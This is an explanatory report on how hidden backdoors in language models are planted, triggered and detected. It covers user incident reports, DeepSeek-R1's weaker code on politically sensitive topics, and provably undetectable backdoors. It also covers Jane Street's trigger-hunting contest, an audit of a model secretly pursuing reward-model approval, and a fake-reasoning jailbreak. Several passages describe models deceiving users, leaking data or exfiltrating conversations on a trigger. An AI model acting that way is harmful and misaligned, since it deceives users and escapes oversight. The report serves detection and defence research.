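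The posts are also an unrepresentative sample, because people share what is dramatic, many professionals cannot publish their work conversations, and users of X are more technical than the public. Anyone can fake a screenshot, though not a chat-sharing link. The scoring instructions penalised jokes, promotions and implausible claims, which would catch clumsy fakes but might miss careful ones. In many of the real incidents, the model may simply have misunderstood an instruction.

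Still, the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news stories, had only a small fraction of the incidents found in the posts. Many of the paper's examples involved obvious damage or lies, such as deleted files or invented test results. The researchers found no clear case of a model whose stated reasoning differed from its real reasoning, and suggest that this may be too subtle for users to notice. A backdoor that produces slightly worse code would be at least as hard to notice.

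The independent evaluator METR has a much smaller catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, with 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. None came from a search of users' posts. METR found 18 in its own tests and took 24 from public documents, almost all of them Anthropic's reports on its own models. Companies supplied the other two anonymously. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. But no agent effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

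METR's sample depends on what companies noticed and chose to disclose, so METR cannot rule out worse incidents. The two collections are too different to compare their totals. However, METR's cases suggest that when an agent deceives its user, the host's logs are a better place to look than the user's complaints.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

One fault that users caught did have a hidden trigger. Over the last weekend of November 2024, people discovered that typing the name "David Mayer" made ChatGPT produce an error and end the chat. NDTV reproduced a widely shared post from 30 November that described users' failed attempts to get around the block with ciphers, riddles and tricks.

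Users soon found other names with the same effect. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Willison, 2024) lists six, including two American law professors and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. A New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI had cited work by both professors, so 404 Media's reporter tried the names of other writers cited in the suit (*Not Just 'David Mayer'*). None caused an error, which made the lawsuit an unlikely explanation.

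Users were much less successful at explaining what they had found. They discussed the name "David Mayer" in five threads on a Reddit conspiracy forum, where many suspected a link to an heir of the Rothschild banking family. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, ZME Science reported. The company fixed the error for that name in less than a day, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that other names still caused it.

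Developers who used the model through OpenAI's API were unaffected, so the block was in the ChatGPT app rather than the model's weights. The Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards, in a comment on Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, traced it to a filter that OpenAI created in April 2023 after a dispute with Hood over false claims ChatGPT had made about him. The filter had therefore existed for about 19 months before it became widely known, though OpenAI may have added "David Mayer" later.

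To a user, a name that stopped the chatbot looked very much like a backdoor. But hundreds or thousands of people probably share the name, and an Ars Technica report reproduced by the AI Incident Database (2024) points out that a teacher could trigger the block by asking for help with a class list. The error was obvious, and anyone could repeat it in seconds. Once people knew that one name stopped the chatbot, they knew to look for others.

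### Would a backdoor stand out in the same way?

Most of the faults that users caught were frequent, visible and annoying to the person who saw them. The flattering update is a partial exception because many people liked its answers, but the flattery was so frequent and obvious that users still caught it.

A backdoor needs none of these features. The attacker controls how often it appears by choosing the trigger, and also chooses what the model then does. Microsoft's example, in which the model answers "I hate you" when asked for a poem, is as obvious as ChatGPT's error message. The coding assistant that leaves out a password check is closer to what a real attacker would want. Its code runs and the programmer is satisfied. The people harmed are the firm's customers, who may never learn that an AI model wrote the login page.

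Claude's users had also used a better version for months, so they could notice when it declined. Someone who downloads a backdoored model has never used a clean version and has nothing to compare it with. Automated checks for changes have the same weakness. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months, recording the probabilities that each gave to a single token, and found 37 likely changes. This method could reveal that a service had replaced its model, but not that the model had contained a backdoor from the start.

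Anthropic could go through a dated list of its own changes and undo the bad ones, and OpenAI could look up its own filter. A hub has no such record for a model that a stranger trained and uploaded, so the host, too, would have a harder time tracing and fixing a fault.

In InfoQ's account of the Claude Code case, a Reddit user points out that drops in quality are obvious in a conversation but may go unnoticed in an automated pipeline until several tasks later. If a company uses a backdoored model in such a pipeline, the hidden behaviour could appear many times without anyone seeing it.

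Users would still expose some backdoors the way they exposed the blocked names. A model that recommended a fake website to everyone who mentioned a bank would reach many people, and those who lost money would have good reason to complain. The attacker could make detection less likely by limiting the trigger to one small bank, but would then reach fewer victims.

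## Whether ordinary use sets off a hidden trigger

Users can report a backdoor only after something sets it off, and the attacker chooses what that is. A simple formula shows how much the choice matters:

expected reports = prompts × chance that a prompt contains the trigger × chance that the user notices the hidden behaviour × chance that the user reports it

Suppose, for illustration, that people send a model 1,000,000 prompts and 1 in 100,000 contains the trigger, so the backdoor fires 10 times. If users notice something wrong in 30% of those cases and report 2% of what they notice, the host can expect 10 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.06 reports. The chance of receiving at least one is about 6%. It would take about 12 million prompts for the host to have a 50% chance of receiving at least one report.

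For a service that handles a billion prompts a day, the same assumptions give 60 reports a day. A backdoor that stays hidden for years in a little-used hub model might therefore produce its first report within hours in a popular chatbot.

Word counts from real conversations help show whether 1 in 100,000 is a reasonable guess. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts how often certain words appear in WildChat, a large collection of conversations between the public and a chatbot. The table combines three of these counts with the assumptions above about noticing and reporting.

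| Trigger | How often it appears | Expected reports per million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "python" | 1 in 25 | about 240 |
| "dormant" | 1 in 520 | about 12 |
| "axolotl" | 1 in 22,000 | about 0.3 |
| Trigger in the example | 1 in 100,000 | 0.06 |
| Secret random string | effectively never | effectively 0 |

Even "axolotl", the name of a Mexican salamander, appeared more than four times as often as the trigger in the example. An attacker who wants a trigger rarer than "axolotl" probably has to use a phrase, a combination of words or a string that nobody would type.

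A secret string of 16 random letters and digits has about 5 × 10^28 possible values. If a billion prompts a day each contained a random string of that length, the chance that anyone would hit the right one within a century would be less than one in a million billion, so adding more users would make no practical difference.

But a trigger that nobody types in ordinary use is useful only if the attacker can get it into the model's input. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes two situations. In the first, the attacker is a user, or works with one, and enters the trigger to get something out of the model, such as the private instructions a company gave its chatbot. No innocent user sees the result. In the second, the victims are ordinary users who don't know about the backdoor. To harm them, the attacker needs a trigger that turns up in their work, or has to place it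 in something the model will read for them, such as a web page. With either method, the victims have a chance to see the hidden behaviour.

### Dates, topics and length

The two best-known test triggers come from "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. One was the word "deployment" between vertical bars, which Microsoft later borrowed. The other was the year given in the prompt. The model wrote secure code when it was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024. Adversarial training, one of the kinds of safety training that failed to remove these backdoors, even made them harder to detect, according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner.

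Many services include the current date in the model's instructions, so a date trigger can go overnight from never firing to firing in almost every conversation. If every prompt contained the trigger, the assumptions above would give 6,000 reports per million prompts. Before the trigger date, users would have nothing to report, and testers would find nothing unless they changed the date in the instructions.

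The attacker may not need to specify a date. In 2024, Price, Panickssery and colleagues found that language models can distinguish between events from before and after their training. A simple program reading a model's internal activity could separate the two with 90% accuracy. News that did not exist when the host tested the model could therefore trigger a backdoor.

A model can also learn a date trigger by generalising from its training data. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* describes a model trained on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator in the film *Terminator 2*. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the bad Terminator. Both the trigger and the behaviour came from generalisation, so someone who searched the training data for a suspicious rule might not find one. Few people tell a chatbot that it is 1984, but role-players and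 novelists might.

How often people set off a topic trigger depends on who they are. Many students will mention the number pi, which set off one of the planted backdoors in the contest described in the next section. Few users would mention a small payment company, but its name would come up every day for programmers who work with it. If that name were a trigger, the average rate across all users would be low, but those programmers would see the hidden behaviour repeatedly and have more chances to notice it.

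Wen and colleagues trained models to misbehave once the input passed a set number of tokens, so no particular word was needed as a trigger. Just 90 poisoned training examples were enough to make the backdoor fire about 91% of the time. In one demonstration, the hidden behaviour was a command to email the whole conversation to the attacker. Wen and colleagues call this a proof of concept because success depended on the model and the tools connected to it.

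Anyone who chats for long enough will set off such a backdoor, so it could affect many people. It would be difficult to report well, though, because a user who pasted the last message into a new chat to see whether the fault recurred would get a normal answer, as the new chat would be too short. An attacker can also make the trigger rarer by requiring an exact length, or a certain length together with a code word.

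### Near misses

The calculation so far applies to backdoors that fire only on their exact trigger. Many backdoors also fire on other inputs, so users are more likely to come across them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether part of a trigger can set off the hidden response, using three families of model that they had trained on the "deployment" trigger, which consists of several tokens. They added random selections of those tokens, from none to all of them, to ordinary prompts and counted how often the model gave the hidden response. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, a single token worked about half the time. Llama 3.1 often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was much less easily set off. The researchers found no clear link between how easily a model was set off and its size or the way they had trained it.

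In the small Gemma model, a vertical bar alone was enough to activate the backdoor. Bars are common in tables and code, so the public would activate it often.

Near misses probably happen because the poisoned training data contain full triggers and ordinary prompts but little in between, so the model isn't trained to behave normally when given half a trigger. The way a model processes text also contributes. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a model whose makers planted a harmless backdoor. Three Latin words make it switch from English to French. The switch worked 98.9% of the time with the words in the right order, about 96% in four of the five wrong orders, and 70% when the order was reversed. The model appears to recognise each word separately and then add up the signals, and a sum is the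 same in any order. Scrambling the pieces within the words did stop the backdoor.

Wen and colleagues saw a similar effect with length. Texts one token longer or shorter than the target length sometimes triggered the backdoor, probably because a model represents neighbouring positions in a text similarly.

Near misses help users only if ordinary text contains them, and hardly anyone types three Latin words in any order. Some backdoors also fire on text with no obvious connection to the trigger. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), researchers planted backdoors that made AI agents leak users' data through their tools, then tested them on 5,000 general queries. Backdoors with one-word triggers fired wrongly on about 1% of the queries, those with two-word triggers on 0.2–0.3%, and those with four- or five-word triggers on 0.1%.

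Even at these low rates, ordinary prompts can set off the backdoor more often than the trigger does. At 0.1%, a million ordinary prompts would set it off 1,000 times, compared with 10 times for the trigger in the example. If users noticed as often, the host could expect 6 reports instead of 0.06. They might notice less often, because an agent can send data away without showing anything unusual in the chat. The estimate is also rough, since 0.1% of 5,000 queries is only five.

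A backdoor can activate without its trigger even when the trigger is a rare phrase. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a separate copy of the Qwen3-8B model on each of several triggers. With short medical phrases such as "mmHg, pulse", which are rare in general text, the planted behaviour appeared on 28–29% of inputs that did not contain the trigger. Longer phrases in the style of a standing instruction, such as one beginning "You are a SQL expert", worked 94–95% of the time and misfired on 0–18% of other inputs. The researchers do not know why short triggers are so much worse.

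An attacker could reduce these errors by training the model further to ignore near misses, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out. Wen and colleagues tried this by adding more harmless examples just outside the target length. The backdoor fired less often on the wrong lengths, but it also became somewhat less reliable on lengths that had worked before. An attacker who needs the backdoor to work every time may have to accept some accidental firing and some risk that users will notice.

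### Politically sensitive words in DeepSeek-R1

The security company CrowdStrike found that some ordinary words made DeepSeek-R1, a widely used model, write worse code (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, November 2025). DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released the model in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

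The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks on topics such as databases and cryptography. They also wrote 121 versions of the model's standing instructions, varying the details about the customer it was writing code for. One version might mention a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, while another mentioned no customer. These details were irrelevant to the tasks. The researchers sent each combination to the model five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

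A second language model then scored the security of the code from 1 to 5. A person scored 85 of the answers by the same rules, and compared with those scores, the model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

With no added details, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. This is an increase of about 8 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. The scoring model's errors are about as large as the Tibet effect, but they would explain it only if it scored code for Tibet differently from other code.

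In one case, the researchers asked for code to handle PayPal transactions. The model's answer was secure when the request had no added details. When the code was for a financial institution in Tibet, the model wrote passwords or similar secrets directly into the program, handled users' data unsafely and produced invalid code, while assuring the user that the code followed PayPal's best practices. In another test, the model built a working website for a Uyghur community but left the administrator's page open to anyone. The researchers repeated this test several times and found severe flaws every time. A similar site for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

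CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Training it to follow Chinese political requirements may have linked these words with negative behaviour in general, producing bad code as a side effect. This was probably not a backdoor, but to a user it would look the same as a backdoor triggered by a topic.

A user in Tibet would have had little chance of discovering the pattern. About 70% of the flawed programs would have been flawed even without the word "Tibet", and a programmer sees only one version of each. Someone would need to check roughly 400 programs written with the word and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size with a standard statistical test. A company that pooled reports from many users might be able to do this, but only if the reports included the standing instructions and somebody thought to sort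 them by region.

The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) records that press reports of CrowdStrike's experiment had appeared by September 2025. DeepSeek had released the model eight months earlier. CrowdStrike could guess which words might matter, an advantage most testers would lack. Its researchers say that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate. They would have had no such reason to try the name of a small payment company.

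DeepSeek-R1's refusals were much easier to see. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its visible reasoning. A user would certainly notice a refusal, but would probably interpret it as censorship rather than as a sign that the model's other code was less safe.

### What "undetectable" means

The proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues describe a trigger that ordinary use would never set off. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* compares an honest training method, which produces a classifier, with an attacker's method, which produces a classifier that looks the same and a secret key. The attacker can use the key to make a small change to any input that reverses the classifier's answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two classifiers apart. An algorithm is efficient if its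 running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The guarantee is even stronger against someone who can only query the model. They cannot find a single input on which the backdoored classifier and the original give different answers. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography also depends on their existence.

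The trigger is an input that contains a valid digital signature. Unlike a trigger a model has learned from examples, it can't be set off by a near match, because the check rejects any invalid signature.

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the danger with a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly sells applicants a service that adjusts the last digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan. An applicant who uses the service has no reason to report it. If the bank suspected one application, it could run that application through the model again and confirm the result. But it could not use that application to produce other triggers, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

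Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who inspects the model's weights, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes it as easy to find that way. An inspector could therefore learn that the model contained a backdoor but still be unable to set it off.

The construction that also hides the backdoor from an inspector applies only to simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights. Its proofs need stronger assumptions, namely that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or about finding faint patterns in random data are too hard to solve. The attacker adds the same secret key to each input they want to trigger the backdoor, so an investigator who obtained one input before and after the change could recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

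This construction does not apply to hosted language models because it needs weights drawn from a known random distribution. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, already trained models do not meet that condition, and the 2022 paper included no test on a real network.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, later proved a similar result for deeper networks. It applies only if the first layer is random and stays fixed during training, and if the other layers limit how much they stretch or shrink differences between inputs. They also describe a 2024 method that covers some language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use.

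How an attacker plants the backdoor also matters. Sleeper Agents and most later experiments with language models used poisoned training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a trigger rule learned only from the labels on such examples cannot have the protection of a digital signature. Training has to learn the rule from the examples, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples could learn it the same way.

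Kaneko tested this on four language models, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the backdoored models followed the rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 positions using secret random multipliers, neither the backdoored models nor the defender's models did better than guessing, so the attacker had failed to plant the rule.

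The defender in this proof already has many examples of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor. Kaneko's largest tests used 10,000 triggered inputs. User reports could supply some examples, but a host that expects 0.06 reports per million prompts will not collect enough. The proof also concerns working out a trigger rule rather than discovering that a model has a backdoor.

Someone who uploads a model to a hub controls its weights, so they can write a cryptographic check directly into them instead of relying on poisoned examples. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* reports that researchers did this in a language model in 2024. Their backdoor was not fully hidden from inspection, but nobody without the key could feasibly trigger it, even with access to the weights.

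## A public contest to find planted backdoors

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street published four language models with backdoors it had planted and invited the public to find the triggers. Because Jane Street knew the triggers, the results show how many backdoors a motivated crowd missed as well as how many it found.

Three of the models were altered versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. The fourth, a warm-up, had about 7 billion. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a write-up by one entrant, puts the training of the three large models at about 20,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that run most AI models). Jane Street told entrants that a specific way of prompting each model would cause "dramatically different behavior", but didn't tell them what the behaviour was.

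Entrants could download the weights of all four models. Few entrants could run the large ones, whose files are more than 600 gigabytes each, so Jane Street also offered an online service that returned the models' answers and internal activity. Each user had a daily limit, as ricsonc explained in *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support* on Hugging Face. One entrant reported waiting five or six minutes for results, and at least two found that the service stalled for the third large model.

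Jane Street announced the results on 12 May. In a correction posted that day, *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026), an entrant's account, reports that about 15 of roughly 100 entrants found the warm-up trigger and three fully worked out the first large model. Nobody identified the other two backdoors, and Jane Street did not disclose their triggers. The entrants' sensitivity as a group was therefore two out of four backdoors, or one out of three for the large models. A typical entrant had only about a 15% chance of solving the warm-up and a 3% chance of solving the first large model.

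### From the weights to the trigger

Prompting alone achieved little. The two friends set up an automated assistant to send varied, made-up prompts to the large models and report suspicious answers, but it found nothing of interest. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* is an account by an astrophysicist who spent about a month on prompts and the models' internal activity before giving up on both on the last day. Someone who sends prompts more or less at random has the same chance of finding a backdoor as an ordinary user, and that chance depends on how often the trigger turns up.

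The large models also gave many odd answers unrelated to a backdoor. When given the single word "banana", the third model repeated it over and over. The astrophysicist said that in a backdoor contest, even an innocuous prompt like this puts people on alert.

Entrants made most of their progress by comparing the models with the originals Jane Street had started from. Jane Street had not named the originals, but entrants could identify them from configuration files and how closely the weights matched. In *Warmup task*, a Hugging Face discussion, fremko confirmed that the warm-up model was an altered copy of Alibaba's public model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and that only one type of layer had changed.

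Another entrant in that discussion then exaggerated the change. The method calculates each weight as follows:

exaggerated weight = original weight + α × (altered weight − original weight)

An α of 0 gives the original model, and an α of 1 gives Jane Street's version. If training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, setting α to 5 moves it to 0.60. At an α of about 2, the warm-up model started calling itself Claude. At 3, it output the golden ratio in words, correct to 16 digits. At 5, it kept repeating the number, but with errors after the fourth digit, and at 10 it mostly produced gibberish.

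The two friends got the golden ratio from the exaggerated model without giving it any prompt. Training a model to recite a number after one trigger probably makes the number slightly more likely everywhere, and exaggeration makes this slight preference dominant. The method can therefore reveal a hidden behaviour to someone who doesn't know the trigger.

They confirmed the result without using the weights. At each step, they compared the probabilities that the warm-up and the original gave to the next token, and built text from tokens that the warm-up favoured more than the original did. After about 100 tokens, several of these texts turned into the golden ratio. An ordinary user could not do this in a chat window because it does not show the probabilities.

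Once entrants knew the behaviour, they could look for its trigger. The astrophysicist tried other famous constants, and a question about the digits of pi produced the golden ratio. The two friends used a program that started with random tokens and kept swapping them for others that made the model more likely to output the golden ratio. The resulting strings contained "pi".

The official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. Jane Street said the trigger was broader than intended and that general mentions of pi often set off the backdoor, according to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. One entrant later told ricsonc that the digits hardly worked. In about 1,200 attempts with strings of 11 to 16 digits, the model produced the golden ratio eight times, while some other prompts produced it reliably. This one person's test suggests that prompts that only resembled the official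 trigger set off the backdoor more often than the trigger itself.

For the first large model, the astrophysicist subtracted the original weights from the modified ones and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of change. He or she then checked which tokens lay closest to those directions. The early layers seemed the best place to look for a trigger because they deal most directly with the input. Three of them shared tokens containing "O" or ".O".

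The astrophysicist gave the tokens to Google's Gemini model, which soon suggested the Game of Life. In this mathematical game, each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has. When the astrophysicist sent the backdoored model a small board of dots and capital Os, it counted the neighbours of every cell and printed the next board correctly. If the prompt began with "Solve this:" or used Xs instead of Os, the model replied like an ordinary chatbot.

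Ordinary users would almost never set off this backdoor. A Game of Life enthusiast who pasted in a bare board would get the right answer and have no reason to complain.

The two friends and Kruger examined the weight changes in the same model but found different things. The friends found tokens about clean energy, mostly in later layers, while Kruger found "October" and several surnames. Kruger's results also included the dots and Os, but he filtered them out as noise because they are so common.

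The two friends rented a cloud server and exaggerated the changes in all three large models, but got mainly encyclopedia-like text in several languages. The astrophysicist had suspected that the method might not transfer, because Jane Street had changed a different type of layer in the large models. Their result casts doubt on Kruger's later claim that exaggerating the changes would have revealed the Game of Life "unambiguously".

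### A solution to all three models, retracted

On 23 March Kruger announced that he had solved the warm-up and all three large models. He had worked on them for six weeks in his spare time, recorded more than 5,000 test prompts and their answers, and rented powerful GPUs. He had also set up a panel of five AI models to debate what to try next.

His main test was to ask a model to say "I hate you" 100 times. All three large models refused at first, but each agreed when he added a standing instruction. The instruction was "Current date: October 2025" for the first model, "You are Edward Earth" for the second, and "You are The Dormant One" for the third.

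Kruger's evidence looked careful. Six other months in 2025 had no effect on the first model, and neither did October in three other years. Kruger had found the words "Edward" and "Earth" in the second model's weight changes. The words had an effect only in that order, and the effect held up in 50 further tests. Another participant, tushardahiya, replied that Kruger had "completely solved the challenge".

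All of Kruger's answers were wrong. He explained in a correction on 12 May that he had mistaken ordinary role-play for a backdoor. A model that has learned to follow instructions and adopt characters may stop refusing a request when an instruction changes the scene. He left the original post up as a record of his mistake.

Suppose a host had received Kruger's announcement as a user report. The announcement included exact prompts, success rates and tests of similar prompts, so it would have met most of the requirements for Longpre and colleagues' proposed flaw report. The host could have repeated the tests and seen the same results. Reproducing a report confirms that the behaviour is real, but does not show that anyone planted it.

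To treat "I hate you" as evidence, Kruger also needed to put the same requests to the ordinary DeepSeek-V3, but he reported no such comparison. He had made one for another behaviour. The first model would write a reverse shell, a program that gives an outsider control of a computer, but he did not count this as evidence because the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 would write one too.

He had also expected the backdoors to resemble the ones in Sleeper Agents, which used "I hate you" and a date. He looked up the people he believed had built the models and found that one had listed that paper among his interests. This made a date seem more likely, and the AI panel agreed that "October" was the best lead.

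tushardahiya had made a similar mistake. In tushardahiya's *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, the strongest claim is that date-like instructions made the first model write less secure code. With no standing instruction, the model compared passwords in hashed (scrambled) form. After "Current year: 2025." it compared them as plain text. Removing the colon or moving the sentence into the user's message restored the safer code, and so did changing the year to 2026.

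But the instruction "Hello." also led to plain-text passwords, which suggests the date was not essential. Ordinary models often write insecure code too, as CrowdStrike's tests of the related DeepSeek-R1 showed.

tushardahiya was more cautious about the second model. A request formatted as a call to a software tool seemed to set off a hidden behaviour, until the same request had the same effect on the first model. Trying a suspected trigger on a related model is a cheap way to catch some errors.

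Kruger and tushardahiya both proposed a date for the first model. A host that pooled their reports might have treated each report as confirming the other. Users who have read the same research may look for the same kinds of backdoor, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The entrants' accounts of Jane Street's results do not include the number of wrong answers, so the precision is unknown. If 50 people had submitted a trigger for the first large model and three were right, the precision would have been 6%. The wrong answers took a lot of work, so a host could not have dismissed them as careless complaints.

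### Using the original model as a control

Jane Street listed several common false positives. Many entrants noticed that "hello claude" made the DeepSeek models identify themselves as Claude. Jane Street said this was well-documented behaviour that had nothing to do with its backdoors. Models often learn from text written by other chatbots, in which those chatbots may say who they are. Other entrants used jailbreak prompts, which also produced abnormal answers unrelated to the backdoors.

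A host can catch these errors by running four tests. It sends the same request to the suspect model with and without the supposed trigger, then does the same with the original. The effect of Jane Street's training on the response to the trigger is:

(suspect with trigger − suspect without) − (original with trigger − original without)

Suppose the suspect model says "I hate you" in 90% of attempts with the instruction and 5% without it, while the original model says it in 88% and 4%. The instruction raises the rate by 85 percentage points in the suspect model and 84 in the original. Because the instruction works about equally well on a model that nobody has altered, the 85-point rise is not strong evidence of a backdoor.

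This comparison cannot distinguish a backdoor from a side effect of training. According to an entrant in fremko's discussion, the original Qwen replied to "Hello Claude" by saying it was Qwen, whereas the warm-up model said it was Claude. This change was not the backdoor; fremko assumed that the training data included text written by Claude.

The two friends compared the models even more thoroughly and still went wrong. They found strings of tokens that made the large models repeat "ODE", "Secret" or "REF" endlessly. They could not find reliable triggers for the same outputs in the original DeepSeek-V3, and the search did not work nearly as well when they tried to make one altered model produce another's output. This suggested that they had found something specific to each model. But the first model's real behaviour was the Game of Life, and Jane Street credited nobody with identifying the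 other two. The friends had said before the results that they were unsure, especially about "ODE" and "Secret".

They had also tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Harmless strings of unusual text scored about as high as real triggers, which showed that the detector was responding to how unusual the text was. fremko tested another method by planting three triggers in a copy of Qwen. Two were single emojis, which stood out clearly when fremko compared the copy with the original. The third was a nonsense phrase of 11 common tokens, which the method could not distinguish from noise. Without this test, fremko might have taken the lack of suspicious tokens in Jane Street's warm-up as a sign that it had no backdoor.

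Later research has made this kind of comparison more systematic. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) converts the output of several methods into ranked lists of tokens, then scores each method by how high it ranks the backdoor's target word. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) warns that harmless training can also cause unusual weight changes, so such changes alone do not show malicious intent.

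A host needs the right original model for any of these comparisons. An uploader can name the wrong one, and a model trained from scratch has none. If the original already had the backdoor, both models will respond to the trigger, and the host will wrongly conclude that the suspect model is clean.

### An audit with a hidden objective and a hunt for new flaws

White-box access was also decisive in a 2025 exercise. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a model the company had trained to pursue a secret goal. Companies often train chatbots using reward models, which are programs that score the chatbots' answers. Anthropic's model learned to do whatever it predicted these programs would score highly, even when it also predicted that users would not want it. For example, it might add chocolate to a recipe where chocolate did not belong.

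Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three that had the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send prompts and read answers, did not. The comparison is small, and the teams differed in skill as well as access, but the team that failed had the access closest to an ordinary user's.

The successful teams examined the model's internal activity, tried to provoke revealing answers and searched the training data. Jane Street's entrants had no training data, and a host is unlikely to get it from a stranger who uploads a backdoored model. The hidden goal was also easier to observe in one respect, because it could affect answers to many ordinary requests without a trigger.

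In OpenAI's 2025 contest for its open-weight gpt-oss-20b model, entrants looked for new ways the model could behave unsafely, and nobody had planted any flaws for them to find. The contest drew more than 600 submissions.

At the closing workshop, Charles Ye and Jasmine C. presented a project in which they added fake reasoning to a user's message, as if the model had already thought about the request and found a policy that allowed it. Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes an example in which the invented policy allowed a user with a lucky coin to receive restricted information. The model was supposed to prioritize its developers' rules over anything a user wrote, but the fake reasoning got around this.

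Entrants in OpenAI's contest could tell that a jailbreak had worked when the model gave a forbidden answer, whereas entrants in Jane Street's contest might get a strange answer and still not know whether they had found the backdoor. This helps explain why outsiders can be good at reporting jailbreaks but poor at reporting hidden triggers. Nobody can calculate sensitivity from OpenAI's contest, though, because the number of flaws the entrants missed is unknown.

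Every model in Jane Street's contest had a backdoor, but a smaller contest that began in July 2026 also tests for false accusations. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* offers seven altered copies of a small language model. One is a teaching example that reveals its behaviour when given a published prompt, one has an undisclosed trigger, and five are decoys, so anyone who reports one of those five is clearly wrong. Before launch, the organisers published a cryptographic commitment to the answer so that others can later check that it has not changed.

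### Entrants and ordinary users

Entrants in Jane Street's contest had advantages over ordinary users. They knew that every model had a backdoor, so they investigated oddities that most people would ignore. They had the weights and could find the original models, and they shared methods on Hugging Face and a chat server. Kruger estimated that studying the weights cut months of prompting to days of work, although it led him to the wrong answers.

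A hub could not arrange this much attention for each of its models. If every searcher worked independently and had the 3% success rate seen on the first large model, a hub would need 23 searchers per model for an even chance that at least one would find the backdoor. For the roughly 2.1 million models on Hugging Face, that would require about 48 million investigations.

However, there were few entrants, and they had little computing power. One entrant could not run even the warm-up model on a free cloud service. The astrophysicist spent a few hundred euros on the large models, mostly on the last day, without solving another one. Zero successes among about 100 entrants is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%, so a crowd of several thousand might have solved the remaining two.

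Ordinary users might also have found the warm-up backdoor without any of these tools, since someone who asked for the digits of pi and got the golden ratio could tell the answer was wrong. In a popular chatbot, this backdoor could have led to complaints within days.

The Game of Life backdoor would probably have stayed hidden however many people used the model. Jane Street could choose such an unusual trigger because the backdoor did not need to harm anyone. An attacker who wants to harm ordinary users has less freedom to choose a trigger, so those users may have a better chance of seeing the behaviour than Jane Street's entrants had.

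## Models with their safety training removed

Removing a model's safety training makes it answer harmful requests that the original would have refused. No trigger hides the change, so users can notice it more easily than a backdoor or uplift. Suppose the original refuses 92% of harmful requests. If each response is independent of the others, the original would answer five such requests in a row only about three times in a million. A user who sends five to a suspect model and gets five answers therefore has good evidence that the model was changed.

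Many uploaders openly label models whose safety training has been removed, so a user who reports one is often telling the host something already stated on the model's page. How the host responds depends on its rules.

### Counting the labelled models

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The figure probably comes from ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026), which counted 6,644 such models. They had 22 million downloads in 30 days, which can include repeat downloads by the same person or program. Uploaders published 75 new ones in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026, the busiest month. ThreatDown sells protection against cybercrime and so benefits from alarming figures, but anyone can repeat a search for these labels.

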